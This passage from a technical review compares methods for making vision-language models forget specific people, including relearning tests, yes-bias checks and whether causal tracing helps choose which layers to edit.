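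HFRU did best by a wide margin. It changes only the image encoder and penalises answers that contain words associated with the forgotten person. RAZOR also changes the encoder but did much worse, so changing the encoder isn't sufficient by itself. The researchers who ran this comparison also developed HFRU, so an independent test would be useful.

The yes-or-no test counts any answer other than "yes" as forgetting, so a model that always said yes would seem to recognise everyone. Questions with the wrong name would show whether this was happening. The same problem affects a test by Sun and colleagues, who showed a model two pieces of evidence about one person, such as two photographs, and asked whether they belonged together. After one edit to the smallest Qwen3-VL, "yes" answers rose from 42.5 to 92.5 per cent for people the model was meant to forget, and from 34 to 74 per cent for people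 the edit was meant to leave alone. The edit therefore probably made the model more likely to say yes in general.

Reversing the question gives stronger evidence that the forgetting is incomplete. Sun and colleagues made the same kind of edit to the largest Qwen3-VL model they tested. When asked for a detail about a forgotten person, the edited model was right only 4 per cent of the time. When given the detail and asked whose it was, it was right 60 per cent of the time. They tested only facts that the model had known in both directions before the edit.

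### Whether the knowledge returns

If a little retraining restores a model's ability to recognise a person, the edit probably hid the knowledge instead of removing it. Lin and colleagues retrained their edited models on some of the forgotten people's photographs, labelled with the original model's answers. For models edited with SLUG, retraining on 1 per cent of the photographs (at most 15) reversed more than 80 per cent of the forgetting. Forgetting was hardest to reverse in models edited with MMUnlearner, which recovered large numbers of names only after retraining on half of the photographs. Training on unrelated pictures did not restore the names.

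The retraining pictures showed the forgotten people, so the models might have learned some of them afresh. Ko and colleagues avoided this by retraining on up to 30 per cent of the forgotten people and testing the model on the others. After gradient ascent, this retraining raised correct answers about the others by 30 points, which must have come largely from knowledge still in the model. The rise was only 3 points with their own method, PAVA, which trains a few selected layers to forget private facts while preserving the model's answers about clothing, hair and background in the same photographs. But PAVA had left much of the knowledge in the model, cutting correct answers about the forgotten people only from 84 to 36 per cent. It also cut those about retained people from 83 to 75 per cent.

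### Whether finding where a model stores something helps to change it

PAVA chooses its layers by looking for where the model stores identity. That seems an obvious way to proceed, but Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that it had little basis in language models. They used causal tracing, the technique that X-Edit later adapted. GPT-J, a language model from 2021, gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the location of the Space Needle. Adding noise to the words "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activity in a few neighbouring layers and calculate

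tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

The effect is 1 if those layers bring the answer back completely and 0 if they do nothing.

For 652 facts, Hase and colleagues compared the tracing effect with how well editing one layer made the model give a new, false answer. At the layer that researchers usually edited, the correlation was −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent. Some layers are therefore better to edit than others, but tracing a fact doesn't show which layer is best to edit for that fact.

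The case is somewhat weaker than these figures suggest, because edits averaged at least 96 per cent success in every layer but the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the conclusion also held for other editing methods, models and measures of success. This makes sense if a fact passes through many layers on its way to the answer, because an edit can then override it in a layer that doesn't store it.

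Later work on language models is divided. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that the problem is tracing methods that look for effects on the output, and that edits should be harder to undo if they target the layers where the model looks up a fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that tracing effects and editing success were almost perfectly correlated across layers in one model (a rank correlation of 0.98) but much less so in another (0.33). *LACUNA* (2026) points out a difficulty for all such studies: nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. It addresses this by choosing in advance which weights will store the information, then training the model to store it there.

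Ko and colleagues traced identity in the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B by swapping one person's photograph for another's, then applied the same forgetting procedure to different parts of its language model. Feed-forward layers process each input position separately, while attention layers move information between positions.

| Layers edited | Forgotten people, per cent correct | Retained people, per cent correct |
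|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 83 |
| Feed-forward, strongest tracing effect | 50 | 77 |
| Feed-forward, middling effect | 66 | 72 |
| Feed-forward, weakest effect | 16 | 17 |
| Feed-forward, random | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Attention, around the strongest effect | 74 | 77 |

Only editing the feed-forward layers with the strongest effect caused substantial forgetting with little damage, so tracing did help. But the attention layers also had a strong effect, and editing them achieved little, as Hase and colleagues would predict. Oddly, editing random layers worked less well than editing those with the weakest effect. Some layers may be fragile regardless of what they store, and each result comes from a single run.

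Cai and colleagues' comparison of layers in CLIP suggests that the choice of layer matters more for side effects than for forgetting. Editing a randomly chosen layer stopped CLIP from naming the target, as did editing the layer that SLUG chose. But accuracy on ImageNet fell from 60 to 33 per cent with the random layer and stayed at 60 with SLUG's. SLUG looks for where a change would do the least harm, which may be more useful than looking for where the model stores a person.

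Ma and colleagues give another reason not to assume that a successful edit changed the part of the model where the information was stored. Training only the projector made their model forget roughly as well as training the projector and the language model together. The projector just passes on information about the picture, so it probably doesn't hold twenty people's health records. Changing it may only have prevented the model from connecting the faces with those records.

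This also helps explain why Ko and colleagues succeeded by editing the language model and HFRU by editing the image encoder. Ko and colleagues measured whether the model could state facts it had just learned about invented people, whereas Lin and colleagues measured whether it could recognise famous faces. Where to edit probably depends on whether the aim is to remove the facts or the recognition.

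Face-selective units are involved in recognizing people, and they might be most useful for choosing which model to edit. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared models with the same data and forgetting methods, and found that forgetting did less collateral damage in models that kept different kinds of knowledge more separate. The dual-task network of Dobs, Martinez and colleagues largely separates identifying people from classifying objects, so a developer might be able to remove all face identification from such a network with little effect on object classification. Removing the network's recognition of one person would be harder, because it uses the same filters to identify everybody else.
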